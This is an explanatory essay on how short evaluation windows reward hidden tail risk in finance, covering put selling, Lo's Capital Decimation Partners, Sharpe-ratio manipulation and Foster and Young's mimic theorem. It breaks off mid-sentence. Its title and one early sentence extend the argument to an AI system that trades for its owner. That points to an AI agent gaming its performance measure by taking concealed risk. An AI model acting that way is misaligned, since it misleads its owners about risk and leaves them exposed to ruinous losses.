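# How short evaluation windows reward hidden tail risk in finance, and what this means for AI agents

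## What does it mean to hide risk in the tail?

Tail risk is the risk of a rare loss far larger than an investment's ordinary ups and downs. The name comes from statistics, where the far ends of a probability distribution are called its tails. A strategy that carries tail risk usually brings in a small, steady gain while nothing goes wrong. The risk is hidden when an employer or client looks only at results from the quiet years, because those results show the gain but not the risk, and the gain may be mistaken for skill. How easily the risk stays hidden depends on the evaluation window, the period over which someone measures results before deciding on pay, promotion or further investment.

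Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, gave a reason why concealed risk tends to be tail risk. Investors follow a fund's results through periodic reports. A manager who wants to look better than his rivals can take extra risk. If that risk causes frequent losses, they will appear in the reports, but if it causes a severe loss only rarely, most reports will not show it. The same reasoning applies to a bank's trading desk or an AI system that trades for its owner.

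### A strategy that nearly always wins

Suppose a strategy has a 99% chance of gaining 1% each month and a 1% chance of losing 99%, independently of other months. Its expected monthly return is 0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 99%, which is zero. An investor could get the same expected return with far less risk by holding cash that earns no interest.

The chance of getting through a given number of months without the loss is 0.99 raised to that number.

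| Length of record | Chance of no loss | Value of $100 if no loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 88.6% | $113 |
| 3 years | 69.6% | $143 |
| 5 years | 54.7% | $182 |
| 10 years | 29.9% | $330 |

So a worthless strategy is more likely than not to go five years without a loss. The loss comes after 100 months on average, a little over eight years.

A clean record of this strategy also contains no variation, because every month is +1%. Investors commonly measure risk by volatility, the standard deviation of returns, which is zero for sixty identical months. The strategy's true volatility, which counts the rare loss at its actual probability, is about 10% a month.

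### Selling insurance, and borrowing to sell more

One way to build the example in an ordinary market is to sell put options. The investor guide *Options Basics* defines a put as the right to sell a security at a fixed price, the strike price, until a set date. The holder pays a premium for this right, and the seller must buy the security if the holder exercises it. If the strike price is well below today's price, the put is far "out of the money" and pays only in a crash, so it works as disaster insurance.

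The economist James Hamilton worked through a case on his blog Econbrowser, at a time when the S&P 500 index of US shares stood near 1250. A put with a strike of 1150 cost about $750 and paid $100 for every point by which the index ended below 1150. Had the index finished at 1000, the holder would have received $15,000, twenty times the premium. The seller has the mirror image of this position: $750 in nearly every outcome, and a bill for many times that amount in the remaining few. (Andrew Lo of MIT built his imaginary fund Capital Decimation Partners on such sales.)

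In the 1%/99% strategy, a manager with $100 million finds an event that has a 1% chance of happening this month and sells options that pay out $100 million in total if it does. At a fair price, the premium is $1 million. If the event doesn't happen, the fund holds $101 million, and the manager repeats the trade the next month. If it does happen, the fund pays out $100 million and has $1 million left.

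*Hedge Fund Wizards* (Foster and Young, 2007) gives a yearly version of this story, with an invented manager named Oz who has a doctorate in physics, many rich acquaintances and no investment record. Oz raises $100 million and sells options on an event to which the market gives a 10% chance. The event could be almost anything, such as a fall in the stock market or a Category 5 hurricane in Florida. He collects $11 million and puts the investors' money and most of the proceeds into Treasury bills to cover the $110 million he might owe. In nine years out of ten he owes nothing and reports a gross return of $15.4 million.

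Many positions that aren't called options have the same pattern of payoffs. Rajan pointed to insurance companies and pension funds that sold guarantees against a company's default. They collected premiums in ordinary times but owed a large payment in the rare event of a default. An older name for such exposure, "peso risk", comes from borrowing dollars to hold Mexican pesos. The investor earns the difference in interest rates each month until the peso is devalued, which can cause a large loss.

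Leverage, which means borrowing to increase the size of an investment, makes small premiums look impressive. It also increases the risk, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in its investor guide *Hedge Funds*. Suppose a position gains 0.1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 9.9% in the other. A manager with $100 million of clients' money who borrows $900 million more and puts all of it into this position has recreated the 1%/99% strategy, leaving aside interest on the loan. Clients who see only the monthly results cannot tell whether they came from a good investment or from a poor one made ten times larger by borrowing.

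### What the record seems to prove

Clients pay managers for alpha, the return beyond what a strategy's exposure to known risks would earn. Beta, the return that merely compensates for bearing a common risk, is cheap. In a *Financial Times* column of January 2008, which a blog reposted as *Fake alpha, tail risk and compensation in finance* (2008), Rajan explained that anyone can get the return on large US stocks from an index fund for a fraction of a percent in fees. To deserve more, a manager has to beat the index without taking extra risk, which few people can do. Rajan complained that managers without this ability could produce "fake alpha" by taking hidden tail risk and presenting the premium as excess return.

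One example is the top-rated slices of collateralised debt obligations, securities that banks made by bundling loans and dividing the cash flows. These slices paid 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points a year more than corporate bonds with the same AAA rating, to compensate investors for a small chance of default. A manager who disclosed only the rating would have looked very skilled, especially if they borrowed money to increase the investment.

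The most common single number for judging a record is the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ standard deviation of returns

A higher Sharpe ratio means more return per unit of volatility. The CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* distinguishes a version based on expected returns and expected volatility from one based on a fund's actual returns. The two may be close for a skilled manager with a long history, but they are very different for the 1%/99% strategy. With a risk-free rate of zero, its expected ratio is zero. Its historical ratio over any period without a loss is 1% divided by 0, which has no finite value. A client who ranked funds by their historical ratios would have to put this one at the top.

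Actual put sellers have bumpier records than that. The course notes *Tail Risk and Short-Term Capital Management* simulate a fund that each month sells puts with a strike 20% below the market, enough of them to bring in 3% of its assets, and keeps everything else in riskless Treasury securities. Run on US stock returns from the end of 1993 to October 2025, the fund goes bust in August 1998, October 2008 and March 2020, and each time reopens with $50 million. Its Sharpe ratio is about 1.5 without those three months and about −0.13 with them, and its average annual return drops from 25% to −27%. The fund that failed in March 2020 had run for more than eleven years and had grown to $376 million. The notes price every put from one constant volatility, whereas markets usually charge more than that for crash protection. A real fund could therefore have raised the same premium from fewer options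 and would probably have lost less, though there would still be a gap between the two ratios.

### What the manager keeps

Hedge funds, private investment pools that may borrow and trade in derivatives, long charged "two and twenty": 2% of assets a year plus 20% of profits. In symbols,

annual fee = 0.02 × assets + 0.20 × max(profit, 0)

The "max" matters most because it means the manager takes a fifth of a gain and pays nothing towards a loss. Fees have come down somewhat since, but they are still one-sided in this way. The SEC gives a typical range of 1–2% of assets and 15–20% of profit, and the data firm HFR, in *Hedge Fund Launches, Liquidations Rise to Begin Volatile 2026* (2026), estimated industry averages of 1.32% and 15.78% for the first quarter of 2026.

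In the running example, suppose the manager starts with $100 million and charges two and twenty at the end of each year on the assets held at its start. A clean first year brings a profit of $12.7 million, from which the manager takes $2 million for management and $2.5 million as a share of profit. After five clean years, the fees total about $26.7 million and the clients' statements show $148 million. If the bad month comes at the start of year six, the clients' $148 million falls to $1.5 million. They have lost nearly all of what they put in, while the buyers of the insurance have collected and the manager keeps the fees.

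Before fees, the strategy breaks even on average, so the fees come, on average, out of the clients' capital. Allowing for the chance of ruin in each year, the manager can expect to collect about $18.5 million over five years from the fees on clean years alone, and the clients can expect to end with about $81.5 million of their $100 million.

A good record also brings in new clients. Rajan cited research on US mutual funds which found that high returns drew large inflows, while poor returns caused much milder outflows. The fund is therefore likely to be largest when the loss arrives, and to have many clients who joined late and missed most of the good months.

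### When the pattern appears

Hidden tail risk arises when a loss is rare, the evaluation window is shorter than the usual wait for that loss, and people can keep the rewards they collected before it happened.

The loss stays out of the record because it is rare. If the strategy failed in one month out of five, only about 7% of managers would get through a year without a failure, and clients would soon discover the risk.

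A client of the 1%/99% strategy would have to watch for nearly 25 years before the chance of a clean record fell below 5%, and most managers don't stay in one post that long. In his column, Rajan compared the problem to judging someone who writes earthquake insurance, which requires a period long enough to contain earthquakes. *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* modelled funds exposed to sudden market falls and found that option-like pay can lead managers to disregard those falls, especially if they expect to be in post for only a few years. In Makarov and Plantin's (2015) model, from *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, even managers who can find good trades sometimes pass them up for losing trades with hidden tail risk, because these raise clients' opinion of them for a while, and impatient managers do this more.

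*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) described contract terms that would claw back earlier fees as "fairly unusual" in hedge funds, so a manager whose fund fails can usually keep them. The manager does lose future fees and a reputation, and Foster and Young accepted that this might deter someone who is cautious or wants a long career from using such strategies. In the example, though, the manager has $26.7 million to offset those losses.

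### Open risk, fraud and luck

Tail risk is hidden when the person judging the results does not know it is there. An insurer that tells its shareholders it covers earthquakes, and holds reserves against them, is taking tail risk openly. Its business is legitimate, and so is investing in it, and the return may even be good. Hamilton allowed that some put-selling strategies could beat the market on average over a very long run, since somebody has to be paid for bearing a risk that others want to shed. (The 1%/99% strategy has an expected return of zero only to keep the arithmetic simple.) In 1994, several US money market funds, which savers treat almost as cash, came close to falling below their standard value of $1 a share after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly. Rajan recounted that the funds had been using risky derivatives to push up their returns. The same derivatives would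 have been an ordinary speculative investment in a fund that advertised them.

A fund can also hide tail risk while keeping accurate accounts. The SEC's *Hedging Your Bets* describes hedge-fund frauds in which advisers paid early investors with later investors' money, or sent out phony statements to cover up theft. An honest auditor would expose such a fund by checking its bank balance, but would find every gain of the 1%/99% fund in the bank until the month it failed. Although Foster and Young called Oz's fund a scam, they described strategies of his type as "risky but not fraudulent", because the manager can always claim to have disagreed with the market about the odds.

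Luck is harder to separate from hidden tail risk, since a manager who escapes a 1% monthly risk for five years has been lucky. But a strategy that gains or loses 1% on a monthly coin toss, which also has an expected return of zero, has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of twelve winning months in a row, compared with 88.6% for the 1%/99% strategy. A manager who sells tail risk is likely to have a good record for some time but loses most of the money when it ends, whereas a manager whose ordinary luck ends goes on to mediocre results.

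A manager can hide tail risk without knowing it. Some do it on purpose, like the unskilled "mimic" in Foster and Young's theory, who copies a skilled manager's returns. Foster and Young wrote that others sincerely believe they can outsmart the market, and the outcome for clients is much the same. Rajan mentioned managers who think they are hedged because their holdings have not moved together in the past; after Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, assets that had seemed unrelated fell at once. If a hundred managers each run the 1%/99% strategy in good faith, on a hundred unrelated events, about 55 will have no losses after five years, and a client who hires on track record will choose from among them.

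## Why do standard performance measures miss the danger?

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) presents the record of an imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, before explaining its strategy. The fund traded at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999 and did far better than the S&P 500 on most of the usual measures.

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
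| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of $100 | $2,721 | $367 |

(Lo's table labels the last row as total returns of 2,721.3% and 367.1%, but the yearly returns he prints compound to these final values, starting capital included.)

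Lo doubted that many investors would pay hedge-fund fees if they knew the fund only sold puts on the S&P 500. But hedge funds guard their methods and give managers wide discretion, so a client would have had trouble finding out.

### How the fund traded

Each month, on the day that options expired, the fund sold puts with strikes about 7% below the market and no more than three months to run. It sold as many as the margin rules allowed. Margin is the collateral that a seller of options must keep with a broker, and Lo used the Chicago options exchange's formula:

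margin per contract = $100 × (15% of the index − price of the put − points out of the money)

He gave the fund $10 million and capped its margin at its capital divided by 1.66, or about $6 million at the start.

On 20 December 1991 the index stood at 387.04, and a March put with a strike of 360 sold for $462.50 a contract. The formula required $2,639 of margin for each one, so the fund sold 2,300 contracts and collected $1.06 million. By 17 January the index had risen to 418.86 and the puts had lost three-quarters of their value, so the fund had gained $805,000, or 8.1%, in its first month. The margin required on those puts had fallen to $654,000, so the fund could sell 1,950 more at a strike of 390.

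A falling market reversed the process. In October 1992 the index was down 2.6% since the previous month's trade, and the margin on the fund's puts rose from $8.3 million to $10.2 million, more than its capital could support. The fund had to buy back all 2,370 puts at a loss of $385,000 and could sell only 1,873 in their place. (Lo's accounts for 1992 also contain a slip. They credit the first 2,300 puts with $1.87 million of profit, although the fund could not have earned more than the $1.06 million it sold them for. Without the slip, the final $2,721 would be about $2,540.)

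Those first puts gave their buyers the right to sell $83 million of shares to a fund that had $10 million. A fall of about 19% in the index by the March expiry would have wiped out the fund.

In this record, the fund came closest to such a fall in 1998, when it lost 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September, nearly a third of its value in two months. It then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November. It finished the year up 87.3%, against 24.5% for the index, so a client who read only annual reports would have thought 1998 an excellent year.

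The fund's Sharpe ratio also depended heavily on when a client calculated it. Up to the end of 1997, the fund had only two losing months, the worse at −2.8%, and its monthly returns give a Sharpe ratio of about 3.3 if the risk-free rate was 0.4% a month. Including the next two years lowers the ratio to 1.94, although the strategy did not change.

### When the client can see every position

An obvious answer is to make the manager disclose what the fund holds. Anyone who saw a list of short puts would recognise the strategy, and Lo thought most sophisticated investors already avoided it. So he invented a second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, which holds 500 securities and no options at all. These are some of its weekly positions in one of them, a share he called XYZ:

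| Week | Price | Shares held |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40.000 | 7,057 |
| 2 | $40.250 | 5,850 |
| 3 | $36.500 | 33,013 |
| 7 | $39.875 | 5,843 |
| 11 | $41.250 | 2,441 |

The fund's trades reproduce the sale of a two-year put on 10 million XYZ shares with a strike of $25, but they look like a respectable strategy of buying when the share gets cheaper and selling when it recovers.

The technique is called delta hedging. An option's delta is the change in its value when the share price moves by $1. Someone who has sold a put gains when the share price rises and loses when it falls. A $1 move changes the value of their position by very little when the price is far above the strike, and by almost $1 when it is far below. A trader can therefore copy the position with borrowed money and shares, buying more shares as the price drops and selling them as it climbs. While the price fluctuates well above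 $25, the fund buys low and sells high, and these small profits replace the premium. But the fund keeps buying if the price collapses. If XYZ ended the two years at $15, the fund would own about 10 million shares and have lost roughly $100 million on a position that began with $282,000 of stock.

A client who saw all of these weekly reports would still not know the risk, because it depends on what the fund will buy after a fall that hasn't happened yet. Lo concluded that disclosing a fund's positions is not the same as disclosing its risk. He added that puts on 500 separate shares bring in more premium than puts on the index, so the second fund's record would probably look even better than the first one's.

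### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and funds also use measures designed for large losses. The best known is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has only a stated small probability of exceeding over a stated period. If a portfolio has a 95% monthly VaR of $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million in only one month out of twenty. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5% of months.

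The 1%/99% strategy has a negative 95% monthly VaR. The catastrophe has only a 1% chance of happening in any month, so the cutoff for the worst 5% of outcomes falls on an ordinary month with a 1% gain. VaR therefore shows no loss even when it is calculated from the exact odds.

With the exact odds, expected shortfall does reveal the danger. The worst 5% of months consist of one part catastrophe and four parts ordinary gain, so

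95% expected shortfall = (1 × 99% − 4 × 1%) ÷ 5 = 19%

But clients have to estimate the figure from a record. In sixty clean months, the worst 5% are three months that each gained 1%, so the estimate shows no loss. One bad month among the sixty raises the estimated loss to 32%, so no five-year record can produce the true figure of 19%.

Expected shortfall has another weakness when a bank uses it to limit what a trader may do. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong, 2017) argues that neither VaR nor expected shortfall restrains traders who care little about extreme losses. Such indifference can be rational, since a trader can lose no more than a job and a reputation, however much the bank loses. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) defines a limit as ineffective if it does not reduce the benefit that a trader with this limited liability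 can obtain, and recounts a proof that expected-shortfall limits are ineffective in many standard market models.

Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of months, can miss a rare disaster. Suppose an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month, and investors fear it so much that they pay 25 times the expected payout for insurance. A trader who insures $100 million collects $250,000. Over the worst 5% of months, payouts average $200,000, so the trader still gains an average of $50,000. Expected shortfall shows no loss, and the trader could sell ten or a hundred times as much without breaching a limit on it. If the insurance cost only its expected payout, selling more would raise expected shortfall, and the limit would bind. But in the Black-Scholes model, the textbook model of option prices, there are always some market states bad enough for insurance against them to be this expensive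 relative to its expected payout.

Two remedies work in these models. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) finds that VaR and expected-shortfall limits become effective again if the bank applies them throughout the trading period, not just once at the start. Armstrong also examined a limit based on a concave utility function, a scoring rule that counts each further dollar of loss more heavily than the last. Even a mildly concave rule restrained the trader. These results assume that the risk manager knows the true odds, but risk managers seldom know them for rare events.

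### 475 years of data

Lo calculated how long it would take to learn the odds from experience. Suppose an event has a probability *p* of happening in any year. The natural estimate of *p* is the fraction of past years in which it happened, and with *T* years of data the standard error of that estimate is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *T*)

If an event has a true probability of 5% a year, estimating that probability with a standard error of one percentage point requires 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² = 475 years of data. Even then, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 7%.

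By the same formula, an investor would need 396 months, or 33 years, of data to estimate the 1%/99% strategy's monthly risk with a standard error of half a percentage point. Even then, the investor could not rule out a risk close to zero or close to 2%.

Risk managers often avoid the problem by assuming that returns follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. They then need only the average and standard deviation, which they can estimate from a few years of data. But hedge-fund returns are often far from normal. Capital Decimation Partners had two very bad months in a row, August and September 1998. A normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation as its returns would produce a month as bad as August about once in a thousand years, and one as bad as September about once in three hundred years.

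Value at risk (VaR) also combines calm markets and crises into a single figure. Lo gave the example of a portfolio with a weekly VaR of $10 million. It would be more useful to know that the VaR was $100 million if the S&P 500 fell by 5% or more and $1 million otherwise.

### Comparing funds and combining them

Clients usually compare many funds and pick from the top of the list, which creates a bias even when nobody is hiding anything. Lo imagined funds without any skill and gave each a score, in effect its Sharpe ratio, drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The best of five such funds has an average score of 1.16, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of thirty 2.04. With thirty funds, the best score is above 1.2 about 97% of the time, so a client will nearly always find a manager who looks talented.

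A longer record soon exposes this sort of luck. Over eight years, the annual Sharpe ratio of a fund with normal returns and no skill has a standard error of about 0.35. Capital Decimation Partners' ratio of 1.94 is more than five standard errors above zero. A client who tested only for luck would therefore have been reassured, even though the gains were premiums for taking on tail risk.

Hedge-fund databases add to the bias. Lo noted that few of them kept the histories of closed funds, partly because their main users were investors looking for funds to invest in. This omission is especially misleading for funds with hidden tail risk, because the loss that would have revealed the risk often closes the fund, and its whole record then disappears from the database.

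Spreading money over many funds ought to help, provided they don't all fail together. Lo built a small model to show why past data may give false comfort on this point. The return of fund *i* in a given month is

*R*ᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢ*M* + *IZ* + *e*ᵢ

Here αᵢ is a constant, *M* is the market's return, βᵢ is the fund's sensitivity to it, and *e*ᵢ is random variation specific to the fund. *Z* is a shock that affects every fund equally. *I* is 1 in a crisis month, which has probability *p*, and 0 in other months.

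Suppose funds have no exposure to the market (βᵢ = 0), and the variance of the shared crisis shock, *Z*, is ten times the variance of each fund's own fluctuations, *e*. The correlation between any two funds is then zero in ordinary months and 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, in a crisis. If a crisis has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month, the correlation over all months is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.1), or just under 0.01. An analyst who calculated the correlation from a long history would conclude that the funds were unrelated. Even a correlation of 0.10 would require the variance of *Z* to be more than a hundred times the variance of *e*.

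In normal times, a portfolio split equally among a hundred of these funds would be a tenth as volatile as a single fund. In a crisis, it would be more than thirty times as volatile as usual, because diversification doesn't reduce a shock that all the funds share.

Lo found a hint of this pattern in actual returns. From January 1996 to November 1999, an index of hedge funds that invested in emerging-market shares had a beta of 0.16 in months when the S&P 500 rose, which made it look almost independent of the US market. In months when the S&P 500 fell, its beta was 1.49. These figures cover only 47 months, including the 1998 crisis.

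### Raising a Sharpe ratio without skill

The manager described so far only sells insurance and waits. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) asked how a manager with no skill could deliberately push the Sharpe ratio as high as possible. They started with the ratio's odd treatment of unusually good returns, which it counts as risk.

In one thought experiment, an analyst could foresee perfectly which half of the firms in each industry would do better over the coming year, and bought that half while betting against the other. Applied to US shares from 1981 to 1999, this impossible strategy made an average of 64% a year and never lost money. Its Sharpe ratio, with equal amounts in each industry, was only 4.26, because some years were much better than others. Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, reportedly had a Sharpe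 ratio of 4.35 after its first 31 months (Till, 2004, *Risk Measurement of Investments in the Satellite Ring of a Core-Satellite Portfolio*).

A manager can therefore raise the ratio by giving up the best outcomes in exchange for a little more return in ordinary ones. Selling call options does this, since a call gives its buyer the gains above a certain price. Selling puts brings in more income in return for larger losses in a crash. Goetzmann and colleagues derived the best possible combination. If *m* is the portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate and *S* is the highest Sharpe ratio available, the excess return in each state of the market should be

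excess return = *m* + (*m* ÷ *S*²) × (1 − *q* ÷ *p*)

where *p* is the true probability of that state and *q* is the probability implied by the price of insurance against it. In a crash *q* is well above *p*, because investors pay extra for protection, so the portfolio takes a large loss there. Since *q* ÷ *p* can't be less than zero, the return can never rise above *m* + *m* ÷ *S*². There is a ceiling on gains and, in the standard models, no matching floor under losses.

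Selling options improves the Sharpe ratio less than one might expect. In one example, a share index had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.631. A manager could raise this to 0.731 by selling the right number of calls against the index. Selling 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below the current price and 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above it gave 0.743, and the theoretical maximum was 0.748. With monthly instead of yearly returns, the best possible gain over the index was between 0.4% and 2.8%.

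Those are expected ratios, and a track record that doesn't include a crash can show a far higher one. Till described a simulation by Mark Anson of a manager who sells puts and calls on the S&P 500 while Treasury bills pay 6%. Before the market makes a large move, the manager earns 9% a year with almost no variation, for a Sharpe ratio of 7.14. Once the move has happened, the average return drops to 2.85% and the ratio to −0.85. The move took about seven years to occur on average, but it could take as little as a month or as long as twenty years.

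The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in a hedge fund with this kind of record. Goetzmann and colleagues cited a *Wall Street Journal* account of the fund, Integral Investment Management of Dallas, which had claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. Part of its method seems to have been selling out-of-the-money puts on US share indices. The museum's officials recalled hearing that the fund could guarantee 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets and would lose money only if the relevant stocks fell by more than 30%.

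A manager can also raise the Sharpe ratio by adjusting risk to suit the record so far. Suppose 40% of the evaluation window has passed, the fund's average excess return has been −2% a year with a standard deviation of 15%, and the best Sharpe ratio available from now on is 0.6. If the manager keeps the same volatility, the ratio for the whole window should be about 0.29. With heavy borrowing it rises towards 0.43, because the larger returns expected later outweigh the poor start. After a lucky start, in which the fund has averaged 14% with the same volatility, the manager should instead cut risk and aim for an average excess return of about 8%, to protect the high ratio earned so far.

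Paying managers by their Sharpe ratio can hurt investors even if the managers use no options. Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang found in *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (2007) that a manager who maximises the ratio over a short period worsens the investor's results over a longer one. The loss was significant even when the investor's horizon was not much longer than the manager's.

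### The manipulation-proof measure

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch proposed a replacement in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007). Their measure resembles the average of a concave utility function over the fund's history, and so belongs to the same family as the limits that restrained Armstrong's traders. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, gives the formula as

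Θ = [1 ÷ ((1 − γ)Δt)] × ln{ (1/*T*) × Σ [(1 + *r*ₜ) ÷ (1 + *r*f)]^(1 − γ) }

Here *r*ₜ is the fund's return in period *t*, *r*f is the risk-free rate, *T* is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each period in years. The investor's risk aversion is γ, for which the 2007 article used values of 2 or 3. Θ is the certain yearly return above the risk-free rate that this investor would value as much as the fund's record.

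With γ at 3, the formula raises each month's growth to the power of −2. A month with a 1% gain adds 0.98 to the sum, a month with a 50% loss adds 4, and a month with a 99% loss adds 10,000. Selling crash insurance at a fair price therefore lowers a manager's expected score. Changing the amount of risk in response to earlier results doesn't help either, because each month adds its own term, which the manager can't change later. In this sense a performance measure can be manipulation-proof, although *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that no pay contract can be.

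The 1%/99% strategy is a good test. The table uses a risk-free rate of zero and a γ of 3, and gives Θ as an equivalent monthly return.

| Data | Annual Sharpe ratio | Equivalent certain return per month |
|---|---|---|
| True odds | 0 | −90% |
| 60 months with one loss | −0.18 | −92% |
| 60 months without a loss | No finite value | +1% |

The manipulation-proof measure is much better than the Sharpe ratio when the data include the loss. The Sharpe ratio is then slightly below zero, which suggests a mediocre fund, whereas the manipulation-proof measure rates the strategy as badly as one that loses 90% of its money every month. When the data don't include the loss, the manipulation-proof measure rates the strategy at 1% a month, or about 12% a year, as if it were a safe deposit paying that rate. A more cautious γ doesn't change this rating, because Maillard shows that the measure equals the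 plain return for any record with no volatility, whatever the value of γ.

Milder forms of tail risk are also easily missed. Negative skewness measures how far a distribution leans towards large losses. Maillard calculated that, for a fund with a monthly volatility of 6% and a γ of 3, one unit of it added only about 3% to the total deduction for risk, or less than 0.02 percentage points of return a month. The penalty grew considerably at higher volatilities.

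Capital Decimation Partners is a harder case, because its record does contain a crisis. With a γ of 3 and a risk-free rate of 0.4% a month, the manipulation-proof measure gives the fund a score of about 33% a year on Lo's monthly figures, compared with about 10% for the S&P 500, so an investor using it would also have chosen the fund. Buyers of puts may have overpaid in the 1990s, making the fund a good investment for anyone who could bear the risk. Or the crash that would have justified those prices may not have come in those eight years. No formula applied to the 96 returns can settle this, so an overseer would need information from outside the record, such as a stress test, which recalculates the value of the fund's positions under an assumed crisis. The crisis would not have to be extreme. One extra month with a loss of about 55% would have lowered the fund's score to that of the index,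 and with the puts it held in December 1991, a fall of roughly 14% in the S&P 500 by expiry would have been enough to cause that loss.

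## Can any pay contract separate skill from hidden risk?

A client who can't judge managers by their records would benefit from a contract that only a good manager would sign. In two drafts from 2008 and a version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010, Foster and Young argued that the usual reforms of hedge-fund pay cannot solve this separation problem, which is to attract skilled managers while putting off unskilled ones. They argued that the reforms do help with the alignment problem, which is to make a manager want what the investors want.

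Foster and Young borrowed the idea from the mathematician David Gale, who used it to analyse a board game called Chomp. Gale showed that if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could steal it. So the first player must be able to win, even though Gale couldn't say how. Similarly, Foster and Young's unskilled mimic reproduces a skilled manager's results without knowing how she gets them.

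### Copying a skilled manager's returns

Suppose a skilled manager runs a fund for *T* years. In each year *t*, she multiplies the return on some benchmark, such as Treasury bills, by a factor *x*ₜ of at least 1. A factor of 1.10 means that the fund ends the year 10% ahead of the benchmark. According to the first part of Foster and Young's theorem, a mimic can produce exactly the same series of returns with

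probability of success ≥ 1 ÷ (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₜ), multiplied up to the last year *T*

The proof uses binary options, which pay $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. Leaving interest aside, one year goes as follows.

1. The mimic has *w* dollars in the fund and sells *q* options at a price of *v* each, so the fund now holds *w* + *vq*.
2. If the event happens, the fund will owe *q* dollars. The mimic sells just as many options as the fund can cover, so *w* + *vq* = *q*, which gives *q* = *w* ÷ (1 − *v*).
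3. He chooses an event for which the price is *v* = 1 − 1/*x*. The fund then holds *q* = *xw* dollars.
4. If the event doesn't happen, he keeps all of this money and has matched the skilled manager's result. If it does happen, the fund pays out everything.
5. At a fair price, *v* is also the probability of the event. The fund therefore survives the year with probability 1 − *v* = 1/*x*.

A mimic with $100 million who wants to beat the benchmark by 10%, for example, sells 110 million options at 9.1 cents each. He collects $10 million and has a 90.9% chance of keeping it. If he repeats the trade every year, the probabilities for each year multiply.

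The second part of the theorem is that, under any contract without penalties, the mimic can expect to earn at least as large a share of the fund as the skilled manager does. For example, suppose a fund starts at $1, the benchmark grows by a factor of *y*, and the fee is *f* for a year in which the fund grows by a factor of *xy*. The skilled manager receives *f* from a fund worth *xy*, so her share is *f* ÷ (*xy*). The mimic receives *f* with probability 1/*x*, an average of *f* ÷ *x*. His bets are fairly priced, so they leave the fund's expected value at *y*, and his share is also *f* ÷ (*xy*).

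The strategy also works when the benchmark is risky, such as a share index. The mimic then sells options that pay out in shares of the index, and either multiplies the number of shares in the fund by *x* or loses them all. He can approximate a binary option with ordinary contracts by selling a call with a strike of, say, 5,500 and buying another with a strike of 5,501. He could do all his gambling for the year on a single day and then hold the benchmark until the next report, so an inspector who came on any other day would find only the benchmark asset, such as Treasury bills.

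Foster and Young calculated how often a mimic would get through various periods without failing.

| Return above benchmark | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% a year | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% a year | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% a year | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% a year | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports wouldn't lower these chances. A mimic who has to match a 10% annual advantage day by day takes a much smaller risk each day, and the daily probabilities multiply to the same figure at the end of the year.

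A long record of very high returns is therefore better evidence of skill than a long record of modest ones. If a fund beats its benchmark by 20% a year, a client would have to wait 16 years for a mimic's chance of survival to drop below 5%. The wait would be 31 years at 10% and about a century at 3%.

### Ten years with $100 million

Foster and Young's main example is a fund that starts with $100 million and beats a 5% Treasury yield by 10% every year for ten years. Before fees it grows by 1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155 a year, or 15.5%. The manager charges two and twenty, taking the 2% from the year-end value and the 20% from returns above 5%. Each dollar in the fund at the start of the year then costs the clients

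fee = 0.02 × 1.155 + 0.20 × (0.155 − 0.05) = 0.044

The mimic has a 38.6% chance (1 ÷ 1.1¹⁰) of lasting all ten years. Foster and Young put his expected fees at over $40 million and the skilled manager's fees at over $80 million. However, they apply the 4.4% to the fund's value at the end of each year, when it is a share of the value at the start. Correcting this changes the mimic's expected fees to about $42 million and the skilled manager's fees to about $74 million.

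She earns more dollars because her fund really does grow at 15.5% before fees, while the expected value of his grows at only 5%. Roughly $13 million of his $42 million comes from fees he collects in cases where the fund fails before the ten years are up. His clients finish with $286 million if the fund survives and nothing if it fails. On average they get $110 million, less than the $163 million they could have had from Treasury bills.

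### High-water marks, postponed bonuses and clawbacks

Many hedge funds have a high-water mark, so the manager earns a bonus only when the fund rises above its highest previous value. This stops a manager from collecting twice for the same gain after a loss. But the mimic's fund sets a new high every year until it fails, so he receives every bonus up to that point, and afterward he has no fund left. In the example, a high-water mark wouldn't change either manager's fees.

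Clients could also postpone the bonus. In Foster and Young's version, the manager still takes 2% a year but receives the 20% only when the fund closes after ten years. A fund that survives has then grown to $352 million, and the bonus is

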